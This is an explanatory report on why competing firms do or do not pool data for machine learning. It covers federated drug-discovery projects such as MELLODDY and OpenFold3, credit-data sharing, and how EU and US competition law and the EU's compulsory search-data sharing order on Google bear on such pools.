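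Alkarmi and colleagues compare this with an older scheme from the theory of public goods, which reimburses each firm's costs and charges it for all the data it uses, at the value of the last unit. The older scheme produces the highest total utility, and no firm does worse than it would alone as long as nobody's data harms another firm's model. But the scheme is not reciprocal. In one example with unequal firms, one received 80 per cent of its Shapley share and another 139 per cent. The proof also requires every dataset to be useful to at least three firms, including its owner, so it does not cover a pool of two. For both schemes, Alkarmi and colleagues check whether a single firm would leave, but not whether a group would.

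Firms may leave during training even if the payments would make them better off by the end. In *Pathwise Individual Rationality in Federated Learning*, Meghrazi, Parthasarathy and Perrault (2026) simulated a payment scheme from 2023 and added up each participant's gains and losses round by round. After 200 rounds, between 79 and 100 per cent of participants were still worse off than if they had trained alone. These figures overstate the problem, because the comparison gives a firm that trains alone a finished model from the first round, at no cost. A real firm could also keep using its old model until the shared one was better.

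Capping contributions to limit these losses made matters worse. With tight caps, all contributions fell to zero in 56 of 57 runs. Meghrazi and colleagues instead suggest announcing a period in which firms should expect losses, and letting each firm fit the final layer of the shared model to its own data. When participants' CIFAR-10 data differed greatly, this raised the share of participants doing at least as well as they would alone from 14 to 88 per cent in a typical later round.

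## What has happened in real data pools among rivals

Competing drug companies treat their decades of laboratory results as trade secrets, but since 2019 groups of them have trained models together without showing one another those results. Lenders have pooled data for longer and reveal more of it, sharing individual borrowers' repayment records through credit bureaus. Other attempts have failed, including a shipping platform that several of the largest container lines had joined.

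### Ten drug companies and a partly shared model

Ten companies, including Amgen, AstraZeneca, Bayer, GSK and Novartis, took part in the MELLODDY project from 2019 to 2022, with support from a European research programme. They wanted to predict how compounds behave in laboratory tests, such as tests for toxicity. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) describes the platform. The companies' data covered about 20 million compounds and more than 40,000 tests.

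The companies shared only part of a model. Each company's neural network had a trunk, which turned a compound's chemical structure into a list of numbers, and a head, which used those numbers to predict the results of the company's own tests. In each training round, every company worked out how the trunk should change to fit its own data. A central server added up the ten sets of changes and sent back the total, so all ten companies ended the round with the same trunk. Each company kept the head private, which hid what the company was testing for.

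All ten companies got better models than the ones they had trained alone. Oldenhof and colleagues measure the typical gain as a share of the gap between a company's own model and a perfect one.

| Task | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Classifying compounds as active or inactive | 4% |
| Estimating how active they are | 2% |
| Making confident predictions about unfamiliar compounds | 10% |

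These gains are small. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review that gives 12 per cent for the last row, reports the companies' own classification scores as 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect. Closing 4 per cent of the gap between 0.70 and 1 would raise a score of 0.70 to about 0.71. The gains were larger for tests of toxicity and of how the body absorbs and processes a drug.

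Companies that contributed little data benefited more than those that contributed a lot, according to Andrew Buchanan, a former AstraZeneca scientist. "If you put a lot of data in, you didn't get much out," he told Amsen (2026), in *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data*. Diminishing returns would produce this pattern, as in the earlier road-delay example. But Buchanan gives no figures, and outsiders cannot check his account because the platform anonymised the companies' scores.

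The published results compare each company training alone with training alongside all nine others. They show that no company would have had a better model by itself, so individual rationality held in terms of accuracy. A core test would also have to cover smaller groups, such as five large contributors who might have done nearly as well without the other five.

### Why nobody scored the contributions

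MELLODDY had no rule that tied what a company received to what it gave. Oldenhof and colleagues call the Shapley value the ideal way to score contributions but say it is often infeasible to compute. The platform's secrecy made scoring even harder.

An attacker who saw one company's changes to the trunk could tell with more than 90 per cent accuracy whether a given compound was in that company's data. The companies therefore disguised their changes before sending them. Suppose one company wants to change a number in the trunk by 0.3 and another by 0.5. They agree on a secret number, say 7, which the first adds and the second subtracts. The server receives 7.3 and −6.5, which add up to the correct total of 0.8, but it cannot recover either company's change. MELLODDY also hid the total from the server with another number known only to the companies.

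If a single company leaves the pool, the others may be able to identify its compounds. When the trunk shows traces of a compound before the departure but not afterwards, they can infer that it belonged to the company that left. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest a contract under which companies may join or leave only in groups. This reverses the usual worry about stability, because the contract would hold back a lone company that wanted to leave but allow two or more to leave together.

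Scoring each company's contribution would create the same leak. Measuring what a company's data adds requires training one model with it and another without it, and anyone who sees both models can compare them. A trusted party could run the comparison and publish only the scores, but MELLODDY's design avoided giving anyone that much access.

Computing costs look like a smaller obstacle. In the final year, the companies spent $1.19 million on 219 sets of training and evaluation runs, or about $5,400 per set. At that rate, running one set for each of the 1,023 possible groups of companies would have cost about $5.6 million. The actual cost would probably have been lower because smaller groups have less data to train on.

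Each company chose which tests to include, so without scores it could have held data back. The private heads gave it some reason to include a test, because the joint training produced no head, and so no better predictions, for a test it left out. Bhaskara and colleagues similarly assume that a firm gains nothing on a task it does not report. But a company could later train a new head for the missing test on top of the finished trunk, so the protection is incomplete.

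Oldenhof and colleagues also see no real incentive to sabotage the model, because manipulated data can hurt the saboteur's accuracy more than anyone else's. This argument is weaker if the saboteur can undo its own manipulation, as the dishonest firm can in Dorner and colleagues' model. Disguised updates would also make the culprit hard to identify.

### Joining without knowing what the data is worth

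The ten companies committed before they could judge one another's data. *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* reports that even the similarity between two companies' compounds was secret, so they could not calculate how far their collections overlapped. During the project, they simulated the pool by dividing public data, and their own, among imaginary partners. This helped them choose between training methods, but it did not reliably show what real partners would add, because pieces of one company's collection resemble each other more than two companies' collections do.

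The companies also had safeguards so that they did not have to simply trust whoever ran the platform. Each company kept its data in its own cloud account. An outside firm audited the system, each company's security experts reviewed the findings and the code, and at least three companies had to review any later change. In *Paper comment* (2023), a researcher who joined some of the earliest discussions recalls a "painful" start to the project.

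Public money and the project's experimental status probably made the uncertainty easier to accept. AstraZeneca's Ola Engkvist described MELLODDY to Amsen as a way of understanding the technology. AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson, whose Janssen unit took part in MELLODDY, have each since joined another pool, which suggests they did not consider training with rivals a mistake.

### Five companies and OpenFold3

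The newer pool is used to predict how a drug molecule fits against a protein, because most drugs work by binding to one. The main public archive holds more than 240,000 protein structures, but only about 10,600 include an approved or investigational drug, according to *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network* by Apheris, the technology company that runs the network.

AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda together fine-tuned OpenFold3, a public model from a laboratory at Columbia University. They used 20,167 private structures, roughly tripling the drug-related data available for training. Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data* reports the results on 1,056 other private structures the companies had set aside. A Chinese news report, 网易's *药企的私有数据，正在成为AI药物研发最强燃料* (2026), also gives scores for Boltz-2, the strongest public model tested.

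| Share of test structures predicted well | OpenFold3 before | Boltz-2 | Jointly trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact area between protein and drug | 35.6% | 40.9% | 52.1% |
| Position of the drug | 28.9% | 36.5% | 46.8% |

The improvement came from the private data, because a version of OpenFold3 that the researchers trained only on newer public structures did clearly worse than the joint model. They chose test structures that were unlikely to appear in another company's training data, so the model is less likely to have simply memorised the answers. As of September 2026, however, they had not tested the model on public benchmarks or against the latest systems.

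A company deciding whether to join needs to compare the joint model with one fine-tuned on its own structures alone. The table instead uses OpenFold3, which was trained on none of the private structures, so the gains it shows combine what each company could have gained from its own data with what it gained from the others'. The joint model also beat every model fine-tuned on a single company's structures, but Apheris' network page doesn't give the margin. A full check for blocking coalitions would also need a model for each of the 25 groups of two, three or four that the five companies could form. The joint run alone occupied 80 high-end processors for nearly a month.

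The network's nine members choose which projects to join. Those that take part in a project receive the resulting model and own its weights, which excludes outsiders and members that did not take part. Amsen reported in April 2026 that the companies' training would improve the public version of OpenFold3 for everyone, but that is hard to reconcile with Apheris' ownership terms.

Before training, the companies agreed on a common data format, quality thresholds and a way of setting aside test cases. Each company checked its own structures against these standards because nobody else could inspect them. According to 网易, reconciling file formats and naming conventions was the hardest part of the training. The contributions were broadly similar in size, at several thousand structures per company, so the complaint about MELLODDY's large contributors applied less here.

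None of the five companies could start the next training round until the slowest had finished. Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* explains that this kept faster companies from having more influence on the model. It also meant that one company's delay held up the others, and 24 extra seconds per round add up to 40 minutes over 100 rounds. A company therefore joined only when its equipment and security approvals were ready, and otherwise waited for the next cycle.

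Not every member contributed. Nature named Sanofi and Boehringer Ingelheim among the early members, in a passage quoted in Human Progress' *Drug firms are building their own version of AlphaFold*, but neither was among the five contributors. They may have been reluctant, had other priorities, or missed the training window.

In September 2026 AbbVie, AstraZeneca, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson announced a second project, to predict how tightly drugs bind to their targets. Astex and Takeda are not among its founders. The new project does not block the first arrangement, since all five original contributors keep the model they trained, though it resembles a smaller coalition breaking away. The new project combines protein structures, measurements of binding strength and results from mass screening. If these types of data are complements, the four companies will find it harder to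 determine what each contributed.

### Lilly's models in return for data

Eli Lilly chose a different structure for TuneLab, launched in September 2025, which lets selected biotech companies use models trained on Lilly's own research data. Lilly values that data at more than $1 billion. The first release had 18 models. Access is free and Lilly asks for no intellectual property, according to Drug Discovery News' *Eli Lilly's new AI platform could boost biotechs' productivity*. In return, the biotechs let the models train on their data. *Lilly launches TuneLab, sharing AI drug-discovery models with biotechs* (Buntz, 2025) reports that the biotechs run the models on their own computers and send back only updates, through a platform owned by another company, Rhino Federated Computing.

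These terms require neither equal value nor equal quantity. A biotech with a few hundred compounds gets models built on hundreds of thousands. But Lilly gives up little by serving one more partner, and it collects something from each. Drug Discovery News raises the possibility that Lilly could also gain if its technology becomes the industry standard.

Lilly interviews companies before admitting them, partly to assess the rigour of their science. More than 600 companies applied, and about 50 had passed by April 2026. The interviews can screen out careless laboratories, but Lilly can't tell from them whether a partner will later train the models on its best data or its least valuable.

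The biotechs would gain little from forming their own pool. Suppose Lilly holds 100 units of useful data and 50 biotechs hold one unit each. Together the biotechs would have 50 units, half of what each can get through Lilly alone. Lilly's size keeps the arrangement together and also lets Lilly set the terms. Neither Lilly nor its partners appear to have published how much the exchange has improved the models, so the case for the exchange rests on how many companies want to join.

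### Lenders that share repayment records

Credit bureaus are a much older kind of pool, and their records directly concern the product the members compete over. A lender reports how its borrowers repay and can then look up an applicant's record with other lenders.

In the United Kingdom, lenders have long shared credit data under written Principles of Reciprocity. A lender receives the same level of data that it contributes, and must contribute all the data it has at that level. For example, a lender that reports only defaults can see only other lenders' defaults, while one that reports every payment can see every payment. Because access depends on the type of data and not the number of records, a small lender can consult the records of a very large one. This is close to full exchange within each level, and lenders don't have to estimate what a record is worth.

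Marco Pagano and Tullio Jappelli explained in 1993 why rivals might accept such an arrangement. In their model, a bank knows the borrowers in its own area but cannot judge people who have just moved there. Suppose 100 newcomers apply for loans. The bank would earn 5 on each of the 90 who would repay and lose 60 on each of the 10 who would default. Lending to all of them would lose 150, so the bank turns them all away. With the newcomers' records from other banks, it can lend to only the 90 and earn 450.

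When banks share data about borrowers, it leads to loans that nobody would otherwise have made, but it also lets competitors recognise a bank's good customers. Pagano and Jappelli found that banks have more reason to share when borrowers move often and less when the banks fear new entrants. In a later comparison of countries, they found more bank lending and lower credit risk where lenders shared information. Those countries may also differ in other ways, so sharing may not explain all of the difference.

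The British principles also restrict lenders to certain uses of the data, which include preventing bad debt, over-borrowing and fraud, and recovering debts. Such limits can reduce a firm's loss when a rival learns from its records. They work better for records that lenders look up one at a time than for a trained model, which has no log of whose data influenced a decision.

### Why firms stay out

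In its 2020 data strategy, the European Commission concluded that companies were sharing too little data with one another. It blamed weak economic incentives, including the fear of losing a competitive edge, as well as distrust, unequal bargaining power, fear of misappropriation and unclear legal rights.

Federated learning addresses only some of these concerns. It makes misappropriation harder because the raw data stays with its owner. In the OpenFold3 project, attempts to extract training data from the finished model revealed no usable leak. But federated learning doesn't reduce the harm to a firm when its rivals improve, or settle who should gain most.

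Drug companies often refuse to share their compound collections, even when the compounds have failed, according to the 2026 review *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*. *Federated Learning in Computational Toxicology*, which gives an industrial view, considers merging private research datasets unfeasible because of confidentiality and intellectual property.

Safety data has been a partial exception. *A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models* describes a European project, eTRANSAFE, in which companies shared more than 10,000 drug-safety studies and then explored sharing raw toxicity data. This is plausibly because a toxicity warning saves a rival from an expensive failure without giving it a successful drug. MELLODDY's larger gains on toxicity tests also suggest that toxicity data is a good place for competitors to start.

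Distrust of the operator alone can deter rivals. In 2018, Maersk, then the largest container line, and IBM launched TradeLens, a platform for sharing shipping documents and data on container movements. The head of Hapag-Lloyd, a competitor of Maersk, objected that year that the platform needed to belong to the whole industry, not just its two founders. Hapag-Lloyd joined in 2019, as did MSC and CMA CGM, two of the other largest lines. But in November 2022, Maersk and IBM announced that they would close TradeLens, saying it had not achieved the industry-wide collaboration it needed and was not commercially viable.

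TradeLens shared documents to speed up trade, not data to train models, and it closed for commercial reasons that a neutral owner might not have been able to fix. The drug companies seem to have taken the problem of ownership seriously. Apheris sells no drugs, and the members of its network own the models it helps them train. TuneLab is more like TradeLens because Lilly competes in the industry that TuneLab serves, although an outside company hosts the platform.

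A powerful supplier can instead push rivals to cooperate. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* reports that drug companies have paid for open-source protein models to avoid depending on Google, whose researchers developed AlphaFold. Gradwohl and Tennenholtz's two retailers had a similar reason to cooperate, although the giant they faced was competing for their customers, while Google is a possible supplier to the drug companies.

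### Fixed rules and short commitments

No pool described here is known to compute a core-stable exchange. The drug companies give every participant the same trunk or model, Lilly negotiates with one partner at a time, and British lenders match levels of data. None of them calculates fractions of datasets or searches for blocking coalitions.

Giving every participant the full result may be close to what the theory recommends for drug companies. Full exchange is stable when sharing costs little and partners' better models do little harm. A drug takes 10 to 20 years to develop after scientists identify its target, and Aled Edwards, who heads the Structural Genomics Consortium, told Amsen that AI might cut the first year to six months. A rival's better predictions are therefore a less immediate threat to a drug company than a rival's better recommendations are to a retailer. Two companies working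 on the same target may still see a more immediate threat, and they can leave the structures that matter most to them out of the pool.

Short projects also need less stability. The OpenFold3 group had to stay together for less than ten weeks of training, after which every contributor had the finished model. In the theory, a group that leaves loses everything it received from outsiders, but a company that leaves a model pool after training loses only future improvements. This makes a first project easier to agree on, since nobody can take the result away later, but it weakens the penalty for leaving before the next one.

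Firms can also avoid the problem of dividing credit by creating new public data. Engkvist suggested to Amsen that this might be better than more complex federated learning. AstraZeneca has joined Ligand-AI, a project that publishes data on how proteins interact with small molecules. OpenBind, a British-led project with government funding, aims to release more than 500,000 structures of proteins bound to small molecules within five years, about 25 times as many as the five companies used. It published its first dataset in August 2026. If it comes near its target, companies that shared nothing will have much of what the private pool was set up to provide, but not the structures from rivals' own drug programmes.

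## Competition law and compulsory sharing

A core-stable exchange can still harm customers or the rivals it excludes, and competition authorities may then ban it or fine its members. Authorities can also order a firm to share data it would rather keep to itself.

### What EU law allows rivals to exchange

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between firms that restrict competition. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023) explain how this prohibition applies to data pools and other exchanges of information. The Commission's main concerns are that rivals may use the information to coordinate their prices or catch a firm that undercuts them, and that they may gain a large advantage over firms outside the exchange, which the Commission calls foreclosure.

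Some exchanges, such as telling competitors about future prices, are restrictions "by object", meaning they are so harmful by nature that the Commission does not have to prove their effects. In other cases, the Commission compares the market with what it would be like without the exchange. Firms can defend a restrictive exchange if it brings benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, goes no further than necessary and does not eliminate competition.

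The records most useful for training a model may also be the most sensitive. A retailer forecasting demand wants recent purchase records, but the Commission considers recent data on customers' choices more sensitive than old data if firms use it to plan their strategy. In past cases it treated data on individual firms as historical after more than a year. Raw data may be less sensitive than processed data, especially if each firm analyses it with its own methods.

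Members of a data pool should in principle see only their own information and a combined version of everyone else's. An independent trustee can collect the records and produce the combined version. Federated learning with disguised updates, as in the drug companies' MELLODDY project, seems close to this model, unlike a full exchange of raw records between rivals.

The legal risk also depends on the model's purpose. If several competitors feed sensitive data into one pricing tool, the European Commission may treat this as collusion, even if the firms never contact each other directly. A joint model that predicts whether a molecule is toxic carries much less risk.

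### US law while the agencies reconsider their guidance

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In 2000, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued guidelines on how they would apply the law to collaborations among competitors. These included a safety zone for most collaborations whose participants together held no more than 20 per cent of the market. In a market of ten equal firms, at most two could have pooled data within that limit.

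The DOJ and FTC withdrew their guidelines on competitor collaboration in December 2024 (*DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*, 2026). They considered the guidelines outdated given later court decisions and advances in computer science and business strategy. Andrew Ferguson, who later became the FTC's chairman, dissented (*The FTC and DOJ Seek Public Comment on Antitrust Guidance*, Mondaq).

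In February 2026, the agencies asked for comments on possible new guidance, and the FTC listed information and data sharing among the possible topics. They were still at this stage when Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) reviewed the first quarter of the year. The Sherman Act still applies without guidelines, but firms planning a pool have less information for predicting how the agencies would judge it.

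### A club that shuts out rivals

When ten equal firms compete for customers who always choose the most accurate product, six of them can form a stable club and take the whole market. The Commission would probably find that this club restricts competition by effect, because it meets the three conditions under which foreclosure is possible: the shared data is strategically important, the exchange covers a significant part of the market, and other competitors cannot get access.

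The Commission's usual response is to open the pool on fair, objective, transparent and non-discriminatory terms. In 2022 it closed a case against Insurance Ireland, a trade association that ran a claims database for insurers with 98 per cent of the market, after the association promised fairer access. A pool may charge newcomers a fair fee and require them to contribute data, so it could probably still cut off a member that stopped contributing, which is the threat that keeps members in a core-stable exchange.

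Open access would be best for customers, but the six firms would no longer have a reason to start the pool:

| | Datasets behind the best models | Firms with customers | Market share of each of the six |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pool | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| Club of six | 6 | 6 | 16.7% |
| Pool open to all | 10 | 10 | 10% |

A fee could not solve this problem, because a fee large enough to compensate the six firms for admitting the other four would take the newcomers' entire 40 per cent of the market.

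If the Commission banned the club and the firms then shared nothing, customers would get models trained on one dataset instead of six. The club's members could argue this in their defence, but they would probably fail, because the club leaves four competitors with no customers and its members gain only by taking those customers. Fewer competitors could also mean higher prices, which this model leaves out.

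Customers may benefit most when a data exchange includes firms that are just entering the market. The Commission gives the example of a shared database of financial customers, which helps lenders assess risk and can make entry easier. If established lenders kept a newcomer out of the database, borrowers could lose a possible source of cheaper loans.

Small firms that pool data against a much larger competitor are in a better legal position. An exchange can have restrictive effects only if its members cover a large enough part of the market, because outside competitors can otherwise constrain them. The two retailers that combined their data against a much larger rival would therefore probably face less objection than if they had the market to themselves.

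### A contract that freezes relative market shares

The equal-gain contract improves every firm's model in the same proportion, so their relative market shares stay the same. Each firm remains free to win as many customers as it can, so the contract is not an agreement to share out markets or allocate sales quotas, which the Commission regards as a cartel. The Commission would probably examine the contract's effects before condemning it, but the firms would have trouble showing that it goes no further than necessary.

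In the earlier example, where the larger firm has three units of data and the smaller firm has one, the larger firm shares less than 5 per cent of its data under the contract. It could share about 22 per cent and still earn as much as it would without sharing.

| | Larger firm's profit | Smaller firm's profit | Customers who buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0.450 | 0.200 | 65% |
| Equal-gain contract | 0.480 | 0.213 | 69% |
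| Larger firm gives 22% | 0.450 | 0.272 | 72% |
| Full exchange | 0.400 | 0.400 | 80% |

The Commission could reasonably ask why the larger firm did not share more data. The firms could reply that they could agree only on a contract with a simple rule, and that customers are still better off with it than with no contract.

Fixed relative shares could also make collusion easier. If the two firms expect to keep 60 and 40 per cent of the market, a sudden change may reveal that one has cut its price. The firms could reduce this risk by letting a trustee run the contract and keep each firm's dataset size secret, since that size may reveal how much the firm sells.

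### An equal split of revenue

Tang and colleagues proved that a stable arrangement always exists if the members of each group divide their revenue equally. Of the three outcomes, equal division seems the most likely to be unlawful, because it gives members little reason to cut prices or improve their products. Suppose seven firms split their revenue and one of them spends 10 to win sales worth 30 from another member. The group's total revenue stays the same, and so does the firm's share, so it loses the 10. If it wins the same sales from an outsider, it keeps only a seventh of the 30, or about 4.3, and still loses money.

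*Citizen Publishing Co. v. United States* (1969) is a close American precedent. The Supreme Court ruled against two Tucson newspapers that set prices jointly and pooled their profits in a fixed ratio. It objected to the profit pool partly because it weakened the papers' incentive to compete for readers and advertisers.

The Commission's treatment of market sharing suggests that EU law would prohibit an agreement to pool revenue. A data-sharing purpose would be unlikely to make the agreement lawful, because firms can exchange data without pooling their revenue. The firms could merge instead, but the authorities would review the merger.

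### Search data that Google must share

The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes duties on the largest online platforms whether or not they consent. Article 6(11) requires a designated search engine to let rivals license data on what people search for, which results they see and what they click. The terms must be fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory, and the search engine must anonymise its users' personal data. Google cannot leave this arrangement, so the arrangement can last even if it makes Google worse off.

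In March 2024, Google began offering a dataset that included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words within 13 months. This filter removed more than 90 per cent of distinct queries (Rijo, 2026, *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*). A small search engine already sees plenty of common searches, such as those for the weather, but few rare ones, so the filter removed much of the data that would have helped it most.

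On 16 July 2026, the Commission issued a decision that spells out what Google must provide:

| | Google's earlier offer | Commission's decision |
|---|---|---|
| **Timing** | Quarterly, on average 4.5 months old | Daily records |
| **Location of users** | Country | Small region |
| **Length of access** | Up to 3 years | 5 years |
| **Basis of price** | Value of the data | Cost of sharing it |

AI chatbot providers can also get the data, although Google opposed this. The decision is not a finding that Google broke the law. Google must start sharing the data by January 2027. Breaches of the Act can bring fines of up to 10 per cent of global revenue, or 20 per cent for repeated breaches.

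Google appealed the order in September (Schwartz, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*, 2026). It also asked the court to suspend the order, according to *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (The News International, 2026). The court does not seem to have ruled on that request by November.

Google's main public objection is privacy. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, said in AP's *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android* (2026) that unfamiliar companies would see Europeans' searches without adequate anonymisation. The concern has some basis, because a rare query can identify the person who typed it, though Google also has a commercial reason to prefer a strict filter. Talus (2026), the chair of the European Data Protection Board, urged the Commission in May to monitor the planned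 safeguards closely and warned that they might not be enough in other settings.

The order also depends on figures that only Google has. Search engines that license the data must pass external audits. According to *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says* (Rijo, 2026), DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine, has asked who will check Google's figures on its costs and filtering. Those figures affect the price of the data and how much useful data rivals receive, so Google may gain by misreporting them, much as a firm in a voluntary pool may gain by hiding records.

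### Why voluntary sharing may not restore competition

Jens Prüfer of Tilburg University and Paul de Bijl of the Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets argue that dominant firms have no reason to share data, because their profits come from having more of it than their rivals. In their account, summarised in PYMNTS's *Economists Say Voluntary Data Sharing Won't Save Competition*, the leading firm uses its data to copy rivals' innovations cheaply. Smaller firms expect this and invest less, so the leader's advantage grows until competition is very expensive to restore.

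They expect dominant firms in a voluntary pool to take part in name only and send old or poor-quality data. They also doubt that formulas for fair contributions can work, partly because the value of data changes over time.

Dominant firms sometimes gain from sharing data. In the example above, the larger firm gains from the equal-gain contract, and large British lenders have long shared repayment records. But the larger firm in the example gains partly because its rival stays as far behind as before. If it gives more than 22 per cent of its data, it does worse than with no sharing. A voluntary contract can therefore improve both firms' products without doing much to restore competition.

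Prüfer and de Bijl want competition authorities to decide who must share, and a separate public agency to run the data infrastructure and audit what firms submit. Firms that broke the rules would face real penalties, and courts could review the authorities' decisions. They would require any financial institution with more than 30 per cent of the market to share data on customer behaviour with authorised competitors. The aim is to act before one firm dominates. A firm with 29 per cent might avoid growing, a risk PYMNTS does not mention.

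### Why mandates may reduce data collection

The main economic objection is that firms will collect less data if they have to give it to rivals. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), a case about access to a telephone network, the US Supreme Court warned that forced sharing can reduce the incentive for the dominant firm, its rivals or both to invest. It added that making competitors negotiate may help them collude. The European Commission has a similar concern. Article 101 still applies when a law requires firms to share, so they should exchange only what the law demands.

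In the two-firm example, the incentive changes if the larger firm must give all its data to the smaller one and gets nothing back.

| Extra profit from collecting one more unit | No mandate | Mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Larger firm, which has two units | 0.069 | 0.049 |
| Smaller firm, which has none while its rival has three | 0.200 | 0.038 |

The smaller firm's incentive falls much further, because it already receives three units for free. A mandate meant to help small competitors could therefore leave them dependent on the dominant firm's data.

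Customers may still benefit. Suppose each unit costs 0.06 to collect and the smaller firm has too few users to collect more than one. The larger firm then collects three units without the mandate and two with it. Even so, the proportion of customers who buy rises from 65 to 71 per cent, because the mandate makes the smaller firm's model much better. If the larger firm had kept collecting three units, the figure would have been 78 per cent.

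The mandate does more damage if it stops a firm from launching a product at all. Suppose launching costs the larger firm 0.4, leaving aside the cost of collecting data. The firm would earn 0.45 without the mandate and 0.36 with it, so the mandate would keep it out of the market. The smaller firm would be the only seller, and only half of customers would buy.

Neither calculation fits Google exactly. Search data is a by-product of a service that already exists, so Google would not save much by recording fewer clicks. Compulsory sharing could instead weaken the incentive to build a search engine that attracts users, because a price based on the cost of sharing does not reward that investment. Prüfer and Christoph Schottmüller, in *Competing with Big Data* (2021), argue that incentives are already weak once one firm dominates, because the leader faces little threat and its rivals have little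 hope of catching up. If so, a mandate would discourage less innovation in such a market than in a young one where several firms are still investing to get ahead.

### A narrower duty for connected products

The EU's Data Act deals with the incentive problem by limiting what recipients may do with the data. It covers data from connected products, such as cars, tractors and washing machines. The user of a product can obtain the data it generates and have the manufacturer send it to another company, such as a repair shop or an insurer. Most of the Act has applied since September 2025. As adopted, it also requires manufacturers to design products that come onto the market after 12 September 2026 so that users can access the data directly, where feasible.

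A company that receives the data may not use it to develop a competing product. The manufacturer can usually charge reasonable compensation, and in exceptional cases it can refuse to reveal trade secrets if it would probably suffer serious economic damage. In November 2025, the Commission proposed letting manufacturers also refuse in order to keep trade secrets from reaching countries with weak legal protection. The largest platforms cannot receive data through this route.

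A tractor maker therefore has less to fear from the Data Act than Google has from the Digital Markets Act. Its data may help an independent mechanic compete for repairs, but the Data Act bars a rival manufacturer from using the data to build a better tractor. So the Act can make repairs and insurance more competitive but does little to help new tractor makers catch up.
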